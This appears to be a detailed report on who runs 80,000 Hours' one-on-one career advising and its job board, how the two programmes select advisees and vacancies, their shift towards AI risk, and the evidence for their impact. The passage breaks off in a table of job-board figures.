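# Who runs 80,000 Hours' one-on-one advising and job board, and how they choose people and jobs

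## Who has led the two programmes, and who decides what

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Since 2025 it has focused on the risks from advanced AI. Huon Porteous, Director of Career Services, is in charge of both its one-on-one advising and its curated job board. Laura González Salmerón is Advising Manager. Conor Barnes, Job Board Product Engineer, runs the job board, and Rob Paine is Job Board Associate. These titles come from 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page as of 24 November 2026.

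Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and named it after roughly the number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. An advising call is a free video call in which an advisor discusses a person's career and may offer introductions to people in the field. The job board is a public list of vacancies, fellowships and courses that staff choose. They include some because the work itself bears on a pressing problem, and others because they build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, connections and credentials that let a person do more good later.

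80,000 Hours also has a headhunting team, under Huw Thomas. A hiring manager describes a post, and the team sends back a list of suitable people. The employer pitches the job and assesses the candidates. According to 80,000 Hours' (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025, the programme ran from 2018 to January 2021, stopped because early data made it look less cost-effective than advising, and started again in 2023, for a time under the name "sourcing". Between the restart and mid-2025, the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements (people taking up a job or other opportunity) in which the search had made some difference.

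Automation then cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), the team was shifting its effort back to searches done by a person with AI help, because it thought a few excellent lists for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. In August, 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised for a Talent Database Lead, explaining that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searched had never been in its database.

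Advising, the job board and headhunting make up career services, which was called the one-on-one team until about the start of 2026. It then had 12 of the organisation's 50 primary staff, more than any other team except operations.

The present direction dates from early 2025, a year after Niel Bowerman became chief executive. 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also writes of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. It also counted AI companies among the places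 where an employee can accidentally do a lot of harm. That worry applies most to capabilities roles, the jobs whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful.

Advising and the job board needed to change less than the website or the podcast. Advisors already prioritised people interested in AI risk. The board would keep listing other kinds of work, but hold them to a higher standard, since adding these vacancies takes little away from the search for AI ones, whereas an article on another subject takes up a writer's time. The plan did call for more headhunting capacity, and for staff to approach promising people directly.

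### The succession in advising

| Date | Person | Post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Peter McIntyre | Lead on in-person advice |
| February 2017 | McIntyre and Brenton Mayer | Co-heads of in-person advice |
| September 2018 to 2019 | Unclear | McIntyre had moved to headhunting |
| By about late 2019 | Michelle Hutchinson | Head of advising |
| By November 2020 | Niel Bowerman | Director of the one-on-one team |
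| After February 2022, to late 2025 | Michelle Hutchinson | Director of the one-on-one team |
| Before April 2025, exact dates unclear | Alex Lawsen | Advising Manager |
| From late 2025 | Huon Porteous | Head of the one-on-one team, now Director of Career Services |
| By June 2026 | Laura González Salmerón | Advising Manager |

In-person advice was at first mostly workshops. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that McIntyre, a co-founder of Effective Altruism Australia, had given about 40 of them since March of that year. Mayer, a former doctor, joined as co-head in February 2017, and that month the team gave up workshops for one-on-one coaching, as it then called advising. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) explains that the team switched because appeals at the end of specialist articles, such as the one on AI, were attracting a few very promising readers, and an hour spent coaching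 them produced more valuable career changes than an hour spent on workshops.

There is less information about 2018. McIntyre moved to full-time headhunting that September, according to an appendix to 80,000 Hours' review of the year (80,000 Hours, 2019). The review itself announced that five team leads, whom it did not name, had taken over hiring and managing everyone else (80,000 Hours, 2019). By then there were only two advisors, Hutchinson and Bowerman, according to a line of the review that Griffes (2019) quoted on a forum in *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*. Hutchinson had joined during the year, and Bowerman specialised in AI policy. Mayer may still have led the team, but that is a guess.

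In her question-and-answer thread *How do you decide who to advise?*, which appears to date from late 2019, Hutchinson gave her title as head of advising and wrote that she hired and managed the advisors. She managed one colleague at the time, and another was due the following year. She had come from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which she set up with the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

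80,000 Hours then added a layer of management above advising. In its review of 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) said it had merged advising and headhunting, because the two had begun to overlap, and had made Bowerman director of the combined team. He still had that post in February 2022. Hutchinson succeeded him later, probably by January 2024, when Bowerman became chief executive. In its review of September 2025, 80,000 Hours announced her move to the podcast and said that Porteous would "soon" take over. She is now Director of Studio and Strategy (the studio is the team that makes the podcast). Porteous had worked as an advisor, after a maths and philosophy degree and a year in management consulting.

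### The succession on the job board

The board began in 2017 as a list of about ten jobs, and the first results were weak enough that 80,000 Hours planned no further investment. It is unclear who kept the list that year. During 2018 Maria Gutierrez, who had done graphic design for the organisation for years, went up to half-time as job board manager, and the list grew to more than 50 new vacancies a month. In the thread of about late 2019, Hutchinson credited "Maria" with the board's expansion. In the spring of 2020, when 80,000 Hours (2020) set out what it would and would not provide to the EA community, it still had only one person focused mainly on the board. The year before, that person and various helpers had gone through 20,000 listings and posted 1,000.

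Early in 2022, 80,000 Hours tried to make the job board much bigger. More than 180,000 people had used the board in 2021, and 80,000 Hours wanted millions a year. It advertised for a Head of Job Board at a starting salary of about £72,000 for someone with five years' experience. The advertisement, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2022), said the new head would manage a Curator and possibly further hires. The Curator worked with an outside contractor's team to collect each week's vacancies. The head would report to Bowerman, by then "Director of One-on-One Programme and Job Board", so the two programmes had a common director at least four years before they were called career services.

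It is uncertain who got the job. A product manager named Kush appears on the EA Forum as head of the job board at some point before Barnes, but the dates are missing. Barnes had worked at a startup and as a library cataloguer before joining as a software engineer. By July 2024 he was running the board and answering publicly for its listings at OpenAI. In an undated forum comment he calls himself "the 80,000 Hours job board manager", which describes his work better than his formal title does. The team never became as large as the one described in the 2022 advertisement, probably in part because of automation. Over the two years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours more than halved the staff time the board needed, while clicks through to vacancies doubled.

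### Who makes the decisions

Titles are a poor guide here, because several of the choices that matter to applicants and job-seekers sit well below the director.

Hutchinson hired advisors herself when she was head of advising, and Porteous has run at least one hiring round. In spring 2026, 80,000 Hours was looking for up to three more advisors, who would report to González Salmerón. According to its advertisement, *Open position* (2026), candidates could expect interviews, a work test or a live assessment with an existing advisor, and then several days of assessment, preferably in person. The advertisement does not specify who makes the final decision on an offer.

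The same advertisement lists parts of the programme that a new advisor might take over, one of which is to "own where our bar sits for who we talk to". An advisor in the first year of the job could therefore set the threshold for which applicants get a call. Advisors also have wide discretion over what they tell people. They make their judgements live, in 10 to 12 conversations a week, often with people who know their own field better than the advisor does. A manager cannot listen in on every call, so it is up to advisors to flag any that went badly.

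According to the 2022 advertisement, the head of the job board would be responsible for "setting and implementing policies on what jobs should be listed", and would work out broader strategy and targets with the director, the chief of staff and the chief executive. Barnes seems to have inherited that authority in full. In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and Barnes has said that he made this decision himself, after debate with colleagues. The announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), opens with "we have decided" but makes its argument in the first person singular, saying that the year's AI progress "has convinced me". This was a large decision for one person to make about a public service. It also went further in a direction the organisation as a whole had chosen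 the year before, when it said that the board would raise its bar for work unrelated to AI.

That earlier choice was up to the organisation's leadership, which had only recently become stable. Todd stepped down as chief executive in May 2022 and Howie Lempel replaced him, according to 80,000 Hours' two-year review (2023). After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, Lempel went on leave to run Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that 80,000 Hours was then part of, and Mayer stood in for him. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to come back. A hiring committee chose Bowerman, who took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours has since written that the long interim made ambitious planning difficult.

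Both people who have run 80,000 Hours since the FTX collapse came from its advising team. Mayer had co-headed it. Bowerman, who had been on the team in 2013, returned in 2017 as an AI policy specialist managed by McIntyre. He later directed the one-on-one team and, by 2022, the job board as well, so the person above Porteous has done a version of the same job.

### The board of directors and the money

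80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and split into two legal entities. It explained on the EA Forum that it did so because the UK Charity Commission does not treat advising someone who is considering work at a for-profit company as clearly charitable. The programmes therefore belong to 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company without charitable status. A registered charity, 80,000 Hours Foundation, takes in donations and funds only the clearly charitable part of the work.

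Lawsen, the former Advising Manager, is one of the company's five directors. He is also a Senior Program Officer on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, the funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Another director, Konstantin Sietzy, leads the talent and operations team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that recruits from the same pool of people. Anna Weldon, now at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used to direct internal operations at Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours also consults outside experts, including Rohin Shah, who co-leads the AI alignment team at Google DeepMind. The field is small, so it would be hard to assemble a board that knew it well without such ties. But these ties mean that people with a stake in who gets hired and what gets funded also help to supervise or advise an organisation that steers people towards jobs.

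Coefficient Giving's first grant (made as Open Philanthropy), in 2017, supplied half of a $2.1 million fundraising round. The top five donors together gave 85% of that round. 80,000 Hours was relaxed about this dependence, writing that if its donors ever stopped, "it would probably be for good reason". Open Philanthropy later recommended $1.25 million for general support, one of several grants, and the total had passed $9.8 million by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. 80,000 Hours had spent about $3.2 million from its founding to the end of 2018 and about $6.6 million over 2020 and 2021, so the grants roughly equal everything it spent through 2021, excluding 2019. Some of that money was presumably for later years, so the funder's exact share can't be calculated, but it clearly paid much of the cost. It is uncertain how much it contributes to the budget, which had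 reached $10.4 million by 2024, and whether Lawsen is involved in the grants.

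## Choosing whom to advise, and what the calls achieve

### From the form to the call

The application for an advising call takes about ten minutes. According to Porteous, only two of its questions are substantive: which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing, and which careers they are considering.

An automated system reviews applications first. Staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, the advising page as of late November 2026. Where staff are highly confident that the system's decision matches their own judgement, it may take effect without anyone reading the application. A person still reviews many applications. Staff check the automatic decisions from time to time, and applicants can email to ask for another review.

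80,000 Hours does not give the system's error rate, or the share of applications it decides alone. In November 2025, its *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* described an "AI system" that could decide by itself, but further down told refused applicants that "we read every application individually". Hutchinson had written that sentence in about 2021, when she was reviewing applications herself, so it was probably left over from then. It was gone by July 2026.

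Applicants hear back within two to three weeks. Those who get a call choose their advisor and fill in a preparation document about what they value and which careers appeal to them. 80,000 Hours wrote in about 2023 that advisees have consistently named this document as one of the most valuable parts of advising. The document is public, so anyone can get some of the benefit by spending an hour filling it in.

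With someone early in their career, the advisor usually starts with the path the person is already on. They then set the person's skills aside and discuss what the world needs. Finally, they discuss which of those problems the person could help with and what to do in the next week, month and year. Advisors don't usually edit CVs or rehearse interviews. Afterwards, advisees can join an alumni group on Slack and agree to let advisors recommend them for jobs, and some advisors stay in touch. In a September 2023 EA Forum Q&A run by Abigail Hoskin, *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, one advisor estimated that each advisee took about 2.25 hours of focused work and that a full-time advisor did about 400 calls a year.

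### What a refused applicant gets

80,000 Hours often suggests someone else to talk to, or sends resources such as a book. Rejected applicants can apply again and use the AI advisor, which doesn't require an application.

The AI advisor began as a test version called AdvisorBot in late 2025. Addison, Luca and colleagues wrote in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (September 2026) that it ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The advisor searches the job board, remembers what users have told it and emails them about deadlines. Users can also add their details to the headhunting database, so hiring managers may still hear of people who were refused a call.

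Three years earlier, the advisors had decided against a chatbot, arguing in Hoskin's thread that bad advice from it could damage the organisation's reputation and that anyone who wanted one could ask ChatGPT to act as an advisor. Models have improved greatly since then, but Addison still reports seeing poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing any conclusions with a friend or mentor. The developers test whether the AI advisor gives empty encouragement to users who rightly suspect that a job is beyond them. Users rate it 6.0 out of 7 on average, from 911 responses. The request for a rating appears only after its fourth message, so the average excludes people who give up sooner.

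In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* presented the AI advisor as "Step 1" and a human call as "Step 2". By late November, it again put the application for a human call first and suggested the AI advisor to people unsure whether they were a fit.

The advisors' former manager (evidently Alex Lawsen, who had left about a month before) wrote in Hoskin's thread that when people told 80,000 Hours in a survey that advising had harmed them, the most common reason was that they had been turned down and felt demoralised. He added that the numbers were very low, but that people who were harmed may not have answered the survey. At least one of the advisors in the thread had once applied for a call and been refused.

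### How the criteria moved

In 2020, 80,000 Hours typically aimed its advising at newcomers. Hutchinson (2020) said on a podcast that advising tended to be more useful to people who shared the organisation's views on the most pressing problems, had no close connections yet at EA organisations, and were fairly free to move for work. Most of these people were early in their careers and tended to underrate themselves, according to Vaidehi's notes on the interview, *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*. Someone with excellent prospects could be a low priority if Hutchinson had little to tell them.

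By November 2025, 80,000 Hours was no longer listing a lack of connections. It said it was most helpful to people who:

- took an analytical approach to choosing a career;
- aimed to do the most good, including over the long term;
- were open to the possibility of rapid AI progress in the near future;
- hoped to work on one of its pressing problems, especially risks from AI.

A year later, 80,000 Hours had kept all four but added that it was focusing on people "in a position to make a big difference soon", through either their current role or the experience they could bring to a new one. It says this often means at least five years of work, though students can still apply. The September 2026 version of *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* doesn't mention this focus, so 80,000 Hours added it later that autumn.

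The likely reason is the organisation's view of how soon AGI could arrive. In Hoskin's thread, the head of the website had already said that confidence in very short timelines would be a reason to favour older audiences, other things being equal. A student who needs ten years to become useful may be too late to help. Employers also tell 80,000 Hours that experienced people are the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management.

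The automated reviewer may still favour the sort of applicant 80,000 Hours wanted a few years ago. 80,000 Hours gave the same figures in November 2025 and November 2026 for the applications and calls the reviewer is based on, and many of those decisions must date from years when it was looking for different people. Staff may have adjusted the system since then without updating the description.

People whose main interest is outside AI now find it harder to get a call. After the 2025 strategy change, a university group organiser asked whether to keep recommending advising to students. Porteous replied that the team would still talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply "a higher bar" to applicants not primarily interested in AI.

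Advisors also approach people who haven't applied. They had tried this by about 2021, when Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson wrote that it seemed less effective than talking to applicants, though they were fairly uncertain. One advantage of talking to applicants was that advisors could learn a lot about them from the application form beforehand. 80,000 Hours resumed this outreach in 2023, and by 2025 it was offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

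The sharpest published criticism of the selection comes from a commenter on Bowerman and Hutchinson's post, who thought advising did slight harm overall because it discouraged other organisations from entering the field, upset the people it refused, and spent its time on people who would have done well anyway. As an example of such people, the commenter cited a testimonial from the president of Harvard Law School's effective altruism group. Hutchinson replied that her team looked for people it could offer guidance or introductions, which should favour those who needed them. She also pointed out that testimonials describe where people are a year or two after the call. Her team had spent much of the previous year looking for an equally good model that meant refusing fewer people, and had not found one.

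The criticism that 80,000 Hours crowds out others looks weak. A founder of Probably Good, a careers service that covers a wider range of causes, later wrote under 80,000 Hours' 2023 fundraising post that Hutchinson, Bowerman and others there had given it an incredible amount of help. The criticism that advisees would have done well anyway is harder to dismiss, and the 2026 criteria make it more pressing. Someone with five years' experience and an influential job probably has more contacts than the newcomers Hutchinson was looking for in 2020. An hour's advice could still matter more for that person, because more depends on what they do next, but only if the call changes it.

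Another reader, who came from a lower-middle-class family and had gone to a university that was not famous, objected that the recommended careers seemed to be for people from elite institutions. 80,000 Hours encourages people from underrepresented backgrounds to apply, which may bring in more of them but does not change what it looks for in applicants.

### Applications and calls

80,000 Hours has published these figures for applications, calls and advisees' average rating of how useful the call was. The last column is calculated from the first two.

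| Year | Applications | Calls | Usefulness (1–7) | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 5.91 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 5.98 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 5.88 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 5.91 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 6.03 | 14 |

Applications grew more than tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold. The last column shows how much scarcer calls became relative to applications. It is not an acceptance rate, because some advisees have more than one call, some people apply more than once, and advisors invite others who may never have applied. Someone who applies late in one year may also have their call in the next.

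The published call figures have also changed between reports. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said the one-on-one team's calls had tripled since 2020, but the later table shows a fivefold rise in advising calls. 80,000 Hours warns that changes in tracking have altered some figures. The older count may also have included headhunters' calls.

80,000 Hours expected to hold about 1,400 calls in 2025, even though becoming more selective had cut the number by about 20%. Outreach may have made up the difference. 80,000 Hours said its four advisors planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, a rate of 1,200 a year. Final totals for 2025 and 2026 are unclear.

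Readers of the December 2023 fundraising post asked whether growth was still worth paying for. One noted that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, but that among the main measures only clicks on job vacancies had grown significantly. 80,000 Hours replied that the advising team had lost a manager and had put more effort into headhunting, outreach and the quality of calls. It accepted that returns were diminishing, but thought further growth was still well above the bar for similar work. When a reader asked for evidence, it said it could not share much of its data because the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses.

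One of these readers quoted 80,000 Hours' earlier admission that its efforts to attract more applicants were bringing diminishing returns. Applications then rose by another 19% in 2024, while calls fell by 13%. Calls clearly didn't fall for lack of applicants, and 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that staffing was the main limit on growth. Fewer calls could still have had as much impact if the team chose applicants better, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

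### How a call steers

Advisors have no script. In an August 2024 question session hosted by Forristal, then a hiring manager at 80,000 Hours, Porteous said he hired people he trusted to respond sensibly to each person's situation. He said he still expected them to mention it if colleagues would disagree with their advice.

An advisor has to judge the person's comparative advantage, meaning the work where they could add more than others could, and whether the person has a realistic picture of the problem they want to work on. According to its 2026 advertisement for advisors, 80,000 Hours wants them to find the introduction or pushback most likely to change what the person does next. 80,000 Hours has also made small grants to people who needed money for a career move.

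According to Vaidehi's notes, Hutchinson usually tried to leave people with a ranked list of options and a way to test the best ones. She often added options, which disappointed advisees who had hoped to narrow them down. She expected most of the value to come from small changes to a plan, such as talking to someone who knew of better jobs to apply for.

80,000 Hours says it made more than 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators in a year. If it held about 1,400 calls that year, that is roughly one introduction per call, though some advisees probably got several and others none.

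In Hoskin's thread, one reader asked how often advisors send people away from AI safety, and another wanted figures to refute the joke that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety". The advisors had no figures, but said they were more likely to point people towards AI safety and similar causes than away from them, though they would defer to what the advisee wanted to do. They said they would explore other work with someone who had burnt out, or who had applied to many AI safety organisations without success. One advisor admitted to having been too optimistic about people's chances of getting technical AI safety jobs until a colleague pointed it out.

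This was in 2023, before AI became the organisation's main focus, so the preference for AI is probably stronger now. 80,000 Hours is open about this preference, and it called its 2025 strategy a "bet" that might not pay off when announcing it. Still, someone who wants a neutral comparison of causes should also talk to somebody else. The AI advisor favours AI safety too, but less strongly. Addison has found that it will help a user look for work in animal welfare, but brings up AI safety when asked which cause to prioritise.

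### Careers after a call

Some former advisees now hold influential positions in AI. 80,000 Hours quotes Rosie Campbell as saying that she became assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, "as a direct result of advising". She is now managing director of Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare that matters morally.

Zac Kenton, now a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, says introductions from his advisor played a big part in getting him an internship at MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal. Vaidehi's notes also describe a tech company employee who had planned to stay another couple of years. Hutchinson suggested applying to DeepMind right away, and the person got a job there.

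Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, is the example from AI policy. He says the calls showed him that his job prospects, and so his opportunities to do good, were broader than he had thought, "even with my heavy involvement in effective altruism". His case is less clear than Campbell's because he does not credit advising with any particular job. He was also the Harvard Law School group president in the complaint about people who needed no help, though Hutchinson believed he had not yet held that post when her team spoke to him. His account supports both sides a little, because he was already well connected but still found the advice useful.

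80,000 Hours chose these stories for its advising page, so they show what a call can do but are weak evidence of how often it happens. By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had recorded 604 "plan changes" across all its programmes, meaning major decisions to pursue a higher-impact path that people said they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. It guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000. It is unclear how many of these changes came from advising.

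### How strong the evidence is

80,000 Hours reports that 95% of advisees would recommend advising to a friend and that 76% changed their plans to something higher impact. It gives no date, sample size or response rate. It reported the same percentages a year earlier, when it said it had helped over 5,000 people. It now says it has spoken to over 8,000, so the percentages may well come from an old survey.

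The average usefulness rating has stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020, on a scale where 4 means "somewhat useful" and 7 means "really useful". In Hoskin's thread, one advisor reported that 75% of their advisees had given a 6 or 7. The overall figure was about 65% in late 2019, according to Vaidehi's notes, but one advisor's results aren't enough to show that the whole team improved. Most people who answer probably find the call worth their time.

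The team has some protection against bad advice. Advisors recorded most calls, with permission, and colleagues reviewed many of the recordings. The former manager gave detailed feedback on more than 100, and twice spent five to ten hours investigating concerns about an advisor. He was satisfied with the outcome both times.

None of this shows how much difference a call makes to a career. The main weakness is probably the lack of a comparison group. 80,000 Hours picked advisees partly for their ability to excel, and they were already thinking hard about a change, so many would have moved to better work without a call. "Higher impact" is also the advisee's own judgement, made after talking to someone with firm views about which work has the most impact.

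80,000 Hours could learn more about what its calls achieve by choosing randomly among borderline applicants and following both those it advised and those it did not. In about late 2019, a forum reader asked Hutchinson whether the organisation had considered having academic researchers study its impact, and pointed out that random selection would be easy because more people wanted advising than could have it. Hutchinson thought it had considered such partnerships, but did not know the details. Such a study would take time, because 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly use its services. It is too early to know what the calls achieve for the experienced people it began to favour in the autumn of 2026.

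## Choosing which jobs to list, and what the board achieves

Anyone can use the job board without applying, so here 80,000 Hours selects vacancies rather than people.

### How a vacancy gets onto the board

A role can qualify for the board because it directly helps with a pressing problem or because it builds career capital, and many roles do both. 80,000 Hours expects career capital to be one of the main benefits of junior roles, even those that deal directly with a priority problem.

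Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations. Experts, colleagues and outsiders also suggest roles. Staff normally review a role in less than a minute if they know the organisation and the type of role. Otherwise, or if they are unsure, they often take longer and sometimes consult an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field. They publish the roles that pass, using a language model to help summarise the job descriptions.

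In under a minute, a reviewer can check that a job belongs to a type the team already likes, but can't learn much about the manager or the project. 80,000 Hours accordingly encourages users to research employers for themselves. It says a listing means that a role may be among the best opportunities for some of its readers, and that it endorses the role and not the organisation. It tells users to draw no conclusion when a role is missing, because staff are likely to overlook good jobs:

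- in problem areas they know less about;
- at new organisations they haven't heard of;
- at large organisations with too many vacancies to go through;
- outside the US and UK, especially where the advertisement isn't in English.

The gap at large organisations may matter most, since 80,000 Hours considers governments and big technology companies crucial in several of its priority areas.

Barnes has also said he would not list a job he thought harmful overall in the hope that a user of the board would do less harm in it than someone else. He considers that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He would not list a job in which someone could do good only by doing it badly, either. He might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, because users tend to know about effective altruism, though he could not think of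 an example. This exception looks shaky, because anyone can find the board through a search engine.

### Which jobs appear first

Staff also rate roles, and the ratings affect what users see first. The board's FAQ, in a version from before July 2026, gives four ways to sort the list. "New" sorts by day of publication and uses the ratings only to order some of the roles within each day. "Closing" puts the nearest deadlines first. The other two combine rating and age, using a formula adapted from one that the link-sharing site Hacker News used to use:

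score = (rating + 1) ÷ (age in workdays)^p × 1,000

The exponent p is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked". A higher exponent makes a role sink faster as it ages. When a role's age doubles, "Recent Ranked" cuts its score to about 29% of its earlier value, and "Ranked" cuts it to about 47%.

In this invented example, an older job has a high rating and a newer one has a low rating:

| Vacancy | Recent Ranked | Ranked |
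|---|---:|---:|
| Rated 9, five workdays old | 10 ÷ 5^1.8 × 1,000 ≈ 552 | 10 ÷ 5^1.1 × 1,000 ≈ 1,703 |
| Rated 2, two workdays old | 3 ÷ 2^1.8 × 1,000 ≈ 862 | 3 ÷ 2^1.1 × 1,000 ≈ 1,400 |

Recent Ranked puts the newer job first, while Ranked puts the better-rated one first. Someone who checks the board every day loses little by using Recent Ranked, but someone who visits once a month would do better with Ranked.

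In late 2025 the team tested other ranking algorithms and concluded that the existing one performed best. It also launched a test version of a user portal, which recommends jobs to each person and tracks their applications.

### Impact or career capital?

In about 2022, a user of the EA Forum complained that people took the board for a list of high-impact jobs and couldn't tell which roles were there mainly to build career capital. The user ran a Twitter poll aimed at the EA community, and 55% of the 140 voters said that they hadn't known the board listed both kinds of role, and that this mattered. The poll can't show how common the misunderstanding was among all the board's users, but evidently even people close to the movement had it.

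The critic was thinking of an engineer who has already built skills at a good company and now wants to do good. That engineer might take a job from the board without realising that staff had listed it as a stepping stone, or even that the employer might be doing harm. The critic wanted 80,000 Hours to list only high-impact jobs and to let people discuss each one publicly.

The job board's managers replied that they couldn't score the two benefits separately, because nearly every role offered some of both and an excellent person could do a lot of good even in a job mainly for learning. But they promised to mark the organisations they recommended most highly, rewrite the FAQ and link to forum discussions of employers. They also added a "Career development" label and filter. In September 2023 the critic called the problem mostly resolved.

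The critic checked the board again in August 2026 and judged it "misleading again" because the explanation was hidden in a small menu. Barnes replied that every card in the category carries the label, and that the explanation is in a menu people commonly use.

Barnes is right that the information is there, but it has become less prominent. At the time of the first complaint, visitors saw a large heading saying that some roles addressed pressing problems directly and others might help them build career capital. In 2026, the heading on the front page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, describes the roles as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". The option to exclude career development is under "Other filters". A newcomer could easily miss the distinction. It became more important that summer, when 80,000 Hours started listing a class of jobs mainly for what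 people would learn in them.

### The narrowing towards AI

In 2025 Barnes reorganised the board around making AGI go well. According to 80,000 Hours, he tested labels for highlighted roles and ways of sorting jobs by relevance as well as date. The page of recommended organisations, which used to show the leading ones in each problem area, shifted its focus to those with promising work on AGI, including some in biosecurity.

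The team kept adding jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare but spent somewhat less time on them. It relied more on outside evaluators to identify good employers and accepted that it might overlook less established ones.

The July 2026 change went much further, ending mid-career and senior listings in those three areas. The board defines junior as one to four years' experience, mid-career as five to nine and senior as ten or more, so the cutoff is about five years. Advising began to favour people with roughly that much experience the same autumn, and both programmes now steer experienced people towards AI.

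Barnes's argument, as 80,000 Hours published it, rests on how soon transformative AI might arrive. He no longer expected AI progress to level off, and he thought transformative AI was quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040. With so little time, he thought the transition was unlikely to go well by default. He concluded that an experienced person would usually do more good by working on AI, even if their concern was human health or animal welfare, because the transition would affect both so much.

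Roles in biosecurity, nuclear security, macrostrategy (research into the big questions about humanity's future) and building effective altruism were unaffected. Entry-level and junior roles in the three areas also stayed, and Barnes planned to widen the criteria for them slightly. He argued that many global health and animal charities in the EA movement teach habits valuable in AI work, such as weighing expected value and not being overconfident.

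Barnes hopes that people who take these junior jobs will later work on AI. He acknowledged that the charities advertising the jobs value them differently, but thought the charities were still better off with the listing. That is probably true when they are hiring, but a charity may train someone for three years and then lose them to a field that 80,000 Hours told them was more important.

He also considered the objection that progress may be harder on AI than on global health, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this. To the objection that some people are better suited to other causes, he replied that fit usually depends on the type of role, not the cause, since every field needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is convincing for an operations manager but much less so for someone who has spent 15 years on malaria or livestock policy, and the listings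 that have gone are the ones for experienced people.

Barnes did not expect to lose much of his audience. Since the change of strategy in 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. These figures partly reflect the board's promotion of AI roles throughout that period. The 8% may also be a large group, since 8% of the board's users in 2021 would be over 14,000 people.

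### Objections from people in other causes

The discontent predates the change of strategy. In *Request for input*, an October 2022 forum thread on how 80,000 Hours had influenced the EA community, one commenter suspected that people interested in global health or animals had felt devalued and become less involved. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that it would be an important harm if the organisation had driven such people away from valuable work.

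The fullest objection came from a reader named Rocky, who commented on the strategy announcement in 2025. Rocky found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and keep a lean version of the old service. Rocky argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace 13 years of refinement, trust and search-engine rankings. Rocky also argued that even if catastrophe was close, the world still needed people to reduce nuclear risks, prepare for pandemics and relieve suffering in the time left, whatever those people believed about AI.

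80,000 Hours agreed in a reply that this work was valuable and said that a separate AI website was still possible. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and it wanted both to reflect how urgent it thought AI was. Barnes wrote in a separate comment, "I hate that this is the timeline we're in," and sympathised with those who felt left behind.

Barnes met part of Rocky's objection by keeping biosecurity and nuclear roles. He did not meet the part about relieving suffering now, at least for experienced people, to whom he recommends other boards such as Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunities Board. He admits that he could be wrong, and that other work is just as valuable on some reasonable views.

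One of the three had already begun to expand. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which took over the EA Opportunities Board in early 2025, decided in April 2026 to add full-time jobs to the board, which had mostly listed internships, volunteering and part-time roles. Agnes (2026), in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, explained that the board's old niche made sense when 80,000 Hours covered full-time jobs in all causes equally. 80,000 Hours and Probably Good helped supply listings. CEA's board had about 7,900 visitors a month by July, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025. Probably Good lists more than 1,200 roles.

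An organiser of the EA group in Cambridge asked which board to recommend, since sending people to several made one-on-one conversations harder. Barnes replied on 13 July, under Agnes's announcement, that the 80,000 Hours board suited people looking for the best opportunities if transformative AI is coming within years, and that others would find more variety elsewhere. Probably Good recommended its own board for the widest range of roles and CEA's for roles where there is more confidence in the impact. Someone with ten years in global health can therefore still find suitable vacancies, but has to know to look on other boards, because the 80,000 Hours board no longer suits them.

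### Vacancies, clicks and placements

80,000 Hours has published the following figures for vacancies and clicks. The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
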